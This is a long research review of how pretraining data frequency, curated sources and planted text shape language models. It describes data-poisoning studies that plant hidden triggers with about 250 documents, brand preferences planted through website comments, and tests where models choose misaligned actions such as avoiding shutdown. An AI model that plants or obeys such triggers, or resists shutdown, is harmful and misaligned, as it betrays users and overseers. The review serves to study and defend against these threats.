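Sampling rates determine how often a model trains on a text, and the extra passes could have four effects. Suppose a model trains several times on a review of a kettle. It may memorise the wording and be able to complete the reviewer's sentences. It may learn a fact, such as how quickly the kettle boils a litre of water, and use it to answer questions worded differently. It may become more likely to recommend this kettle over a rival. Some text can also change how the model itself behaves. For example, training on many stories about AI assistants that admit their mistakes might make the model more likely to admit its own.

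The repetition experiments described earlier, in which each extra pass added less than the last, mostly measured how well models predict text in general. The experiments below measure the four effects more directly, usually by adding text that the researchers wrote or generated.

### Memorised wording and usable facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, so the models could not have learned about them anywhere else. Each biography gave a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and a place of work. The main models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters, and the largest dataset covered 20 million people. They used each model's predictions to calculate how many bits of information it had stored. A biography holds about 48 bits, not counting the name.

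The study counted exposures to a fact, in any wording, rather than passes over a document. One pass over Wikipedia might expose a model to the name of the US capital a thousand times. For a fact that appears only once in the training data, the number of exposures equals the number of passes.

In most of the experiments, the sentences and their order changed each time a person's biography appeared. After training on questions about half of the people, the models could also answer questions about the other half. In another version, each person had one fixed biography, which was repeated 1,000 times in training. These models stored almost as much information, but Allen-Zhu and Li had found in earlier work that models trained on fixed biographies could use almost none of the stored information to answer questions.

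Six passes over a Wikipedia article show the model the same sentences six times, while a fact that also appears in news reports and forum posts comes in several wordings. The question sets that Ettinger and colleagues made from Wikipedia articles may help partly because they put the same facts in different words. The difference between repeating a fact and rewording it probably matters less in a real corpus, where even a fact with only one wording appears among many similar facts with several.

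Exact memorisation also depends on the rest of the training data and on when the model sees the text. *Hubble* (2025) describes models trained on data with passages inserted to study memorisation. It recommends reducing memorisation by diluting such passages in a larger corpus and placing them early in training. An author who wants a model to reproduce a passage word for word would therefore benefit from the opposite conditions, though few authors need that.

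### Useful facts mixed with junk

When the biographies were the only training text, increasing the exposures to each fact from 100 to 1,000 only doubled what Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored, from about 1 bit per parameter to about 2. These figures describe how much a model can hold when it is trained on more facts than it can store, so they don't mean that a large model needs 100 exposures to learn one fact.

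Allen-Zhu and Li then mixed useful text with junk. One-eighth of the training tokens came from the people they wanted the model to learn about. The rest came from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared at all and almost none more than once. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored about a twentieth as much useful information as they had without the junk. More exposures recovered most of the loss:

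| Training text | Exposures to each useful fact | Useful information stored, bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Useful facts only | 1,000 | about 2 |
| Useful facts only | 100 | about 1 |
| With junk | 100 | about 0.05 |
| With junk | 300 | about 0.33 |
| With junk | 600 | about 0.67 |
| With junk | 1,000 | about 0.77 |
| With junk, useful text marked | 100 | about 0.5 |
| With junk, useful text marked | 300 | about 1 |

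For the rows marked in the table, Allen-Zhu and Li put the same special token at the start of every useful document. The models were given no explanation of the token, but at 100 exposures it reduced the loss of capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of two. A model with 100 million parameters would have room for roughly 2 million biographies when trained without junk, 100,000 with junk, and 1 million with junk and the token.

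Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph, and they suggest that developers add domain names to all their training text. Their result is good evidence that a model can learn to store more from a source it can recognise. But the useful facts differed from the junk mainly in how often they recurred, so the models could have learned that marked text was worth storing because it would come up again, without learning that it was accurate.

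The type of junk also mattered. When the other seven-eighths of the text described only 1,000 people over and over, the models learned the useful facts as well as they had without the junk. Web pages that repeat familiar facts may therefore do little harm, while pages full of one-off details, such as product serial numbers, could interfere with learning.

### Thresholds for learning a fact

Real web text competes for a model's capacity in a way that random biographies do not, because a model can always use more capacity to predict web text better. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on invented biographies mixed with educational web pages or the Pile. They counted a fact as learned if the model completed a sentence with exactly the right answer.

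Learning rose abruptly as the biographies' share of the mixture increased. In one set of runs, the accuracy of a 410-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens stayed near zero when biographies made up 30% of the text or less, then jumped to 80% when they made up 40%. Models with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing at shares up to 25%. Increasing model size while keeping the mixture fixed produced a similar jump.

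Longer training barely helped below the threshold. Gu and colleagues kept the biographies at 20% of the training data and trained the 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times, but accuracy was still near zero. The model had enough capacity for the biographies. By Allen-Zhu and Li's measure, it could have stored about 140 million bits, and the 320,000 biographies probably contained less than 20 million.

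Gu and colleagues explain the jumps as a matter of priorities. Training pushes a model to use its limited capacity wherever that improves its predictions the most. If a fact comes up too rarely, the model gains more by getting slightly better at ordinary web text. A larger model has already picked up the most valuable patterns in web text, so rare facts become worth storing sooner. This leads to a rule for the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact:

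threshold frequency ∝ 1 ÷ (model size)^(α + 1)

Here α describes how quickly a model's error on web text falls as the model grows. The fitted value of α predicted an exponent of about 1.28, and the experiments gave 1.15. At the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare.

Frequency in this rule means a share of the training text, so the number of passes alone does not determine whether a fact clears the threshold. If developers train a model of the same size on twice as much text but keep six passes over Wikipedia, each Wikipedia fact becomes half as frequent and could fall below the threshold. If they make both the model and the training text ten times as large, each fact becomes a tenth as frequent but the threshold falls 14-fold, so six passes should work slightly better. This assumes the rule holds for models far larger than the ones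 Gu and colleagues trained.

They also found some support for the rule in real models. They tested Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 models on questions about Wikipedia articles, using each article's page views as a rough measure of how often its facts appear online. Within each family, larger models could generally answer questions about less popular subjects than smaller ones could. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) likewise reports that a model is more likely to recall frequent facts correctly. Popular facts may be easier for other reasons too, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled runs. Gu and colleagues add that a model's overall knowledge of a varied source such as Wikipedia may not jump suddenly, because the facts in it have different thresholds.

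Because of the threshold, a model can learn more from less of a source. When Gu and colleagues continued training a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture with 10% real Wikipedia biographies, discarding half of the biographies led the model to learn four times as many facts, because each remaining one appeared twice as often. Adding very short statements of each person's name, birth date and occupation, totaling 30% of the biographies' original length, led it to learn about 20 times as many facts. A model could therefore learn an obscure fact better from a few brief restatements than from another pass over a long article that mentions it once.

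### Planted text and preferences

Much of the evidence on preferences comes from security researchers, who deliberately add misleading or harmful text to a training corpus to measure how vulnerable models are. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether effects planted in pretraining survive post-training. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of Dolma, with planted text making up 0.1% of the training data.

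Three of the four planted effects persisted. Two of these depended on a trigger, a particular string of characters in the user's message. One trigger made the models produce gibberish, in some cases almost every time, and the other made them repeat text that was meant to stay private. The third, a preference, needed no trigger. Zhang and colleagues planted text favouring one side of 50 product comparisons and the wrong side of 50 factual ones. On new questions about the same pairs, the models more often gave the planted answer a higher probability than its alternative. The fourth, a trigger meant to override safety training, did not measurably persist.

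A preference can survive post-training, but the amount of planted text was large. If Zhang and colleagues divided it evenly, each comparison had about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. In a 30-trillion-token training run, 0.1% would be 30 billion tokens, as much as three passes over all of English Wikipedia. The gibberish effect persisted even at 0.001%, but they did not test preferences below 0.1%. They measured preferences by comparing the probabilities of two prepared answers, so a shift would not always change what a user sees. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of website comments, found that planted text at a rate of 0.1% shifted a 1.3-billion-parameter model's brand preferences by 19 percentage points, but by only 2.6 points after fine-tuning.

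### The 250-document result

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the general assumption that a planted effect needs a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to manipulate. The effect they planted was a trigger that makes a model output gibberish. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents. They also tried other lengths of training for some models and ran each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

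Souly and colleagues found that 250 planted documents were enough to create a hidden trigger in models of every size tested, while 100 were not. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. In further experiments, the researchers resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and planted a trigger that switched its output from English to German. The number of planted documents again mattered much more than their percentage of the training text.

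Training on more ordinary text gradually weakened the language-switching effect, so this may be one defence. Souly and colleagues did not test whether effects planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training, or whether more complex behaviours would need more documents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless effects in large training runs and check how many survive.

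### Why beliefs are different

A planted trigger can be so rare that almost every document containing it is a planted one, so 250 documents can be enough to teach a model what follows it. Adding more ordinary text creates little competition because almost none of that text contains the trigger. The same number of documents may not be enough to change a model's answers on a widely covered subject. If a corpus already has 10,000 documents about a disputed historical event, 250 more would make up only 2.4% of the documents on that event, and the model would have many contrary examples of what usually follows a question about it.

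Experiments on competing claims fit this explanation. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained existing models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters on statements about well-known facts, such as the capital of France. The models favoured the false answer in 5% to 9% of cases when a tenth of the statements were false, 27% to 33% when half were, and over 55% when at least nine-tenths were. But the number of false statements rose along with their share, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two. The extra training data also covered only these facts, which makes it very unlike an ordinary corpus.

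A model may not favour the truth when the evidence is evenly split. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59% of the probability and all the possible errors together 41%. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got only 48.8%. The correct solution kept a small advantage under a different consistent rule, so consistency alone does not determine the outcome. Still, the results suggest that a coherent false account is harder for a model to discard than scattered mistakes.

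None of these experiments kept the number of planted documents fixed while varying the amount of contrary text about the same claim. An experiment that did so would be the best test of whether the 250-document result extends to beliefs. Until someone runs that test, the result seems most relevant to new or obscure subjects, where there is little other text.

### Text about AI and a model's own behaviour

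In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about AI systems changes how it behaves as an AI system. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text from DCLM, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. For two models, they added synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, amounting to about 1% of the text in both phases. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving well when the stakes were high, and the other's showed them deceiving people, seeking power or otherwise misbehaving. They trained a third model on web text after using a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI.

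The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. The misaligned action was the one that went against what the AI's developers or users would want, such as avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered scenarios like those in about two-thirds of the questions, while the remaining questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before post-training:

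| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The positive documents had by far the largest effect, and it extended to questions they were not written for. The negative documents had a much smaller effect, limited to the questions they were written for. Tice and colleagues suggest that the model with the blocklist may have chosen fewer misaligned actions because it had learned less about why an AI system might choose them. The blocklist result is closer than the others to the effect of ordinary publishing, since it comes from text that people had already put on the web.

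All the models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on positive documents still chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary web text (9% of the time, compared with 34%). The harm from negative documents spread throughout training did not last. The model trained on them unexpectedly did better than the ordinary one, possibly because post-training can more easily correct bad behaviour that a model has already learned to represent.

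Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents only near the end of training. One model got about 500 million tokens of them during mid-training, and another got the same amount in a final billion tokens. This was less than a tenth of what the original models had received, but it changed the models' answers more before post-training. After post-training, the model that got positive documents only in the final billion tokens made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the one that had them throughout. Some models that got negative documents late stayed worse after post-training. These results support the idea that late text has more influence per token, which the experiments with constant mixtures could not test. They may depend on the training schedule, since mid-training here began by raising the learning rate again.

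The study by Tice and colleagues is good evidence that pretraining text can affect behaviour, but the test was simple. A model that picks the better of two written actions might act differently during a long task. They trained each model only once and did not use reinforcement learning in post-training. The models trained with positive documents scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests of general ability.

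The amount of text was also far more than one author could write, with about 2,800 positive documents for each matching question. In a 30-trillion-token run, 1% would be 300 billion tokens, or 30 times the length of Wikipedia. A developer could easily generate that much, but one good essay on how AI systems should behave would be only a tiny fraction of it.

### Does the source itself add anything?

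None of these experiments tests whether the same text has more effect because it sits in a trusted source. Zhang and colleagues and Souly and colleagues scattered planted documents through the corpus at random. Tice and colleagues varied the content and timing of their documents, and Gu and colleagues varied how often theirs appeared. If a fact in Wikipedia gets six passes and the same fact on a blog gets one, these studies give reason to expect the model to learn the Wikipedia version better, but the extra passes could explain all of the difference.

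In the nearest test, *Taken out of context* (2023) fine-tuned models on conflicting descriptions of invented chatbots, each attributed to one of two named news sources. Other examples in the training text agreed more often with one source than with the other. The models learned to give the more reliable source's answers. This shows that a model can learn during training which source to follow, but the test used fine-tuning, named the source each time, and included plenty of evidence about which was more reliable.

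Other studies put conflicting documents in the prompt, which is closer to retrieval than to training. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models favour sources with a more credible reputation, while *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that no model it tested consistently relied on the right source.

In pretraining, the model may not recognise where a text came from. Raw Wikipedia markup is easy to identify, but a paragraph of cleaned prose may carry no sign of its source unless the developer adds one. A direct test would put identical new documents into two sources with different reputations, give both the same number of passes at the same points in training, and compare what the models learned. Running the test with and without source labels would show whether any advantage came from the model recognising the source.

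## Whether curated sources give a text the most influence

The case for publishing in curated sources has five premises:

1. Developers make more passes over curated sources than over ordinary web pages.
2. An author can get a particular text into one of these sources.
3. The text survives the processing between the source and the training run.
4. More exposures change the model more.
5. The change survives post-training.

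If all five premises hold, a text in a curated source should influence future models more than the same text elsewhere. But "influence" can mean at least three things. Effect per document is how much one text changes a model. Total volume is how much text can enter training through a given route, which matters more to a government with thousands of texts than to an essayist with one. Effect per hour is how much an author changes a model for each hour spent writing, submitting and dealing with editors. The five premises are about effect per document, so evidence about volume can't refute them.

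### Passes and admission

Olmo 3 is the best counterexample to the first premise. Ettinger and colleagues made an average of 0.68 passes over Wikipedia and Wikibooks, barely more than the 0.55 over Common Crawl, calculated by dividing the tokens used from each source by the tokens available. They repeated the web pages that scored highest for quality up to seven times, so one of those pages could appear ten times as often as a Wikipedia article. They consider small sources better suited to mid-training, where they used Wikipedia again in the form of exam questions.

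Other curated sources got more passes in the main phase, with 2.4 for arXiv and 3.0 for GitHub code. Wikipedia itself got three or more passes in GPT-3, the Pile, Comma and Soofi S. The premise therefore tends to hold, but an author can't assume it holds for a particular source and model.

For a new argument, the second premise is the hardest to satisfy. Wikipedia bars original research, arXiv turns away unreviewed position papers in computer science, and a newspaper editor can reject the piece. A text can also come too late to be included, since Olmo 3's copies of Wikipedia and arXiv were well over a year older than its newest web pages. The best reply is that authors can choose to write what these sources are likely to accept, such as a well-sourced fact for Wikipedia or a research result for arXiv.

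### Survival

The best evidence for the third premise comes from *Anti-AI in the Wild*, in which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran unfiltered samples through reconstructions of four public filtering pipelines. StarCoder2's filters kept 95.0% of 2,000 raw GitHub files. Of 1,904 raw Common Crawl pages, C4's pipeline kept 15.3%, FineWeb's kept 8.7% and DCLM's kept 0.2%. Only 28.1% of the 1,904 pages were in English. If all the pages that survived were in English, an English page had roughly a 54% chance of surviving C4's pipeline, 31% for FineWeb's and 0.7% for DCLM's.

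This supports the premise for code, but web filters can remove nearly all prose about code. When the researchers ran real documentation from seven software projects through the web pipelines, C4's filters kept 55.3% of it, but FineWeb's kept only 0.3% and DCLM's 0.2%. A manual that would easily be kept as part of a repository might therefore be filtered out if a crawler found it on a website.

Passing a quality filter also doesn't show that a text is accurate. Zhang and colleagues collected text and code from Poison Fountain, a service that gives crawlers deliberately faulty material. Human annotators found errors in 66.5% of the code files they checked, but 93.6% of all the service's code files passed StarCoder2's filters, almost the same rate as for real code.

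### Comments on ordinary websites

Graf and colleagues tested a rival to the curated sources: comments that outsiders leave on other people's websites. They wanted to know how much text could reach a training corpus this way. They posted nothing on real sites, to avoid harming users, and instead used saved pages to estimate the chance of inclusion in three stages:

1. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4%.
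2. They replaced existing comments with short test passages and extracted the text of each page. The passages survived 71.9% of the time.
3. They applied Olmo 3's filters, which kept 5.5% of the remaining pages. The rule-based filters kept 28.8%, the language filters kept 40.4% of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of what was left.

inclusion probability = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An outsider's comment could enter the corpus through about 0.13% of crawled pages. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the data pool for Olmo 3. Graf and colleagues conclude that comments could affect more documents than Wikipedia contains.

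These percentages are not directly comparable, because 0.13% is a share of pages before filtering and 0.067% is a share of documents afterward. If pages with comments survive filtering about as often as other pages, about 2.4% (3.4% × 71.9%) of the surviving web pages could carry the planted text. That is around 35 times the number of Wikipedia documents, so the published comparison understates the possible reach.

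Other assumptions make the reach look larger than it is. In a separate count, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) accepted posts from people without an account. Counting only such pages reduces the 2.4% to about 0.55%. The test passages were short, averaging 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. Posting one on every open page in the crawl would add about 2.7 billion tokens to a pool the size of Dolma 3, compared with 3.7 billion from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. Reaching that total would require every comment to succeed, but some sites have protections against automated posting that saved pages don't show.

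Even so, the study is a good reason to doubt that curated sources carry the most text into training. The open web is so large that a small chance per page adds up. Adverts are an exception among third-party text. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots in saved pages and found no text adverts, so buying adverts would not get text into these corpora.

The study challenges claims about volume, but curated sources still have an advantage per document. A comment on a page with a comment section had about a 4% chance of inclusion (0.719 × 0.055), so it would have 0.04 expected exposures if the page appeared once in training. A sentence in Olmo 3's copy of Wikipedia had 0.68, or 17 times as many, even though Wikipedia was hardly upweighted. At seven passes, the most any web page got, the comment would still have only 0.28.

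Olmo 3's filters are also only one public pipeline, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently.

### What the exposures do

Graf and colleagues then trained models to see whether such comments would affect them. For each of three pairs of rival companies, they wrote passages favouring one over the other, such as Boeing over Airbus. They put 40 passages per pair into the training text and used another 20 as a test. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often these models preferred the favoured company than clean models of the same size did.

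| Model size (parameters) | Planted text 0.001%, before post-training | Planted text 0.1%, before post-training | Planted text 0.001%, after | Planted text 0.1%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The results before post-training give mixed support for the fourth premise. More planted text had more effect, but a hundredfold increase less than doubled the shift in the largest model, and nearly all the gain came from the first tenfold increase. At 50 tokens per passage, the largest model was trained on each passage about 260 times even at the lowest rate, and 26,000 times at the highest. The experiment therefore can't show whether six exposures have more effect than one.

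In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested exposure counts closer to those an author's text might get. They re-ran the official mid-training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and replaced a little of the original text with documents of their own. These documents came from 7,814 pairs matched for source, length and difficulty, with one chosen from each pair by coin flip. The official model, trained on the same data apart from the replacements, served as the control.

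The main comparison used arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts that the model had not seen before. A single exposure to a document raised the probability the model gave to each token by about 2% on average, compared with leaving the document out. For arXiv papers shown up to 32 times, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures. This strongly supports the fourth premise, but only for how well a model predicts a text's wording. Gu and colleagues found that a model may still fail to learn a fact that is too rare in its training text, and Souly and colleagues found a similar minimum for planted triggers.

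Other people's papers may also matter more than the author's own. The arXiv papers that Banaei and colleagues left out of the training data became about 4% more probable per token than under the control, apparently because the new model had trained on similar papers. Including a paper raised its per-token probability by only about another 2%.

### Whether the effect lasts

The last two columns of the table above are the main evidence against the fifth premise. Post-training here meant fine-tuning on examples of ordinary chat and safe answers. After post-training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect of the heaviest planting, and the largest kept 14%. When the planted passages had no question-and-answer labels, which makes them more like ordinary comments, the largest model kept none of the effect. With only 20 test passages per pair of companies, shifts of two or three points could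 be chance.

By contrast, Banaei and colleagues found that 89% of their average effect survived the full official post-training, including reinforcement learning, in a model of about the same size. They gave the finished model raw documents and measured how well it predicted them, whereas Graf and colleagues used the chat format and measured which company the model favoured. A model could plausibly keep most of its memory of a text while the assistant's recommendations hardly change.

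Some changes in behaviour do last. In the study by Tice and colleagues, the benefit of positive documents about AI survived post-training that included about 150,000 safety examples. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) also cites two 2025 studies in which behaviour learned in pretraining was harder to remove through post-training than the reverse. But Tice and colleagues used far more text than one person could write. For a single author, the fifth premise seems fairly safe for a model's memory of a text but doubtful for the model's opinions.

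Forgetting also starts before post-training. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, documents shown early in mid-training kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of that phase. They still ended up with nearly as much effect as documents shown later, probably because the higher learning rate at the start made their peak effect larger.

### One essay, five routes

Suppose someone wrote a 2,000-word essay in early 2023 arguing that cities should charge for parking by the minute, and offered it to five places. The table uses Olmo 3's rates because its developers published enough information to calculate them.

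| Route | Admission | Survival of processing | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's own website | Certain | Unknown for this essay, but better than for a typical page | 0.55 on average, from 0 to 7 depending on its score |
| Wikipedia | Refused as original research, though a summary might appear later | Very likely for a summary that editors keep | 0.68 |
| arXiv | Unknown, and only after rewriting it as research | Probably high, but no exact figure | 2.4 |
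| GitHub repository | Certain | Unlikely, because the code collection favours programming lessons | 3.0 on average for code, probably fewer for prose |
| Licensed newspaper | Unknown, and up to an editor | Unknown, and dependent on the contract | Unknown |

Olmo 3 has no separate source of licensed news, and Microsoft AI gives no figure for its own. If the newspaper's website is open to crawlers, the essay could still enter the training data as a web page. Publication there might also lead other people to discuss the argument in their own words. Those discussions could influence a model more than the newspaper's copy, but nobody has measured this.

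The essay's quality score could matter more than where the author publishes it. Ettinger and colleagues give an example in which they drop the lowest-scoring 40% of pages on a topic and repeat the top 5% seven times. If the essay scored in the top 5%, it would appear in training more often if published on the author's own website than on arXiv, even if arXiv were certain to take it. If it got the web average of 0.55 passes, arXiv would be better as long as the paper had more than a 23% chance of getting into the corpus (0.55 ÷ 2.4, the number of passes for an arXiv paper).

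The comparison changes again when we count the author's time. Suppose the essay takes ten hours to write and one to post, and turning it into a research paper takes another 40. At the average rate, the website gives 0.05 expected exposures per hour (0.55 ÷ 11). With an even chance of inclusion, arXiv gives about 0.024 (2.4 × 0.5 ÷ 50). Someone who spends one hour adding a well-sourced fact to Wikipedia would get 0.68 exposures in Olmo 3 and six in Comma, if editors keep it. The hours are invented, but the ranking seems likely to hold for most authors. The most efficient route is Wikipedia for established facts and often an ordinary website for a new argument.

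### Open publication and concealed manipulation

Wanting models to learn from one's writing is not wrong, since authors have always hoped to influence readers they will never meet. It matters more whether other people can see who wrote a text, check it and respond to it. A signed essay meets that standard even if its author had language models in mind, and so does a Wikipedia correction suggested by someone who declares a conflict of interest. Hundreds of comments under invented names fail it because they make one person's opinion look like many people's. Such comments mislead both human readers and models, and site owners have to remove them.

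Poison Fountain is a harder case because its developer discusses it openly and website owners have understandable reasons to object when companies take their work without asking. But the service gives crawlers false material that ordinary visitors don't see, and much of any harm would fall on people who later rely on a model trained on it. Blocking crawlers is a fairer response, although it doesn't stop those that ignore the rules.

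The same standard applies to researchers. Graf and colleagues tested comments on saved pages and on website copies they ran themselves. Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten image datasets they studied about the weaknesses they found, and also warned Wikipedia. The University of Zurich experiment on r/changemyview did not meet that standard.

### What maintainers and developers can do

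Source maintainers can make it harder to add bad text, or remove that text before developers copy it. Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia copy articles into its downloadable dumps in random order or delay releasing the dumps. For comment sections, Graf and colleagues suggest requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and flagging repetitive comments. WordPress, a program for running websites, is used on 85% of the pages with comments, and its default settings allow comments from people without an account. Changing that default could protect a large part of the web at once, but some casual discussion would be lost.

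Graf and colleagues propose that developers remove comments during text extraction or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare snapshots of a page to find text that users have added since the last crawl. Removing every comment would be simplest, but it would also remove readers' corrections to the article.

Quality filters do little to catch fluent falsehoods. DCLM's classifier scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. When Zhang and colleagues used six language models to find the errors in Poison Fountain's text, the models agreed with human annotators far less than the humans agreed with each other. Simple checks on code can also mislead, since real code referred to missing libraries more often than Poison Fountain's did (10.0% against 3.0%). Running the code and testing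 its results would be more reliable but take far more resources.

Developers can also block addresses known to serve such material. The three sites whose output Zhang and colleagues traced into Common Crawl had all been named on Reddit, so a developer who read those posts could have excluded them. Blocking won't exclude sites whose operators keep quiet about them.

Developers with limited time for checking should probably start with the sources they repeat most, because a false claim there appears several times in training. These sources are also much smaller than the web. For Olmo 3, arXiv had 21 billion tokens, while Common Crawl had 8 trillion.
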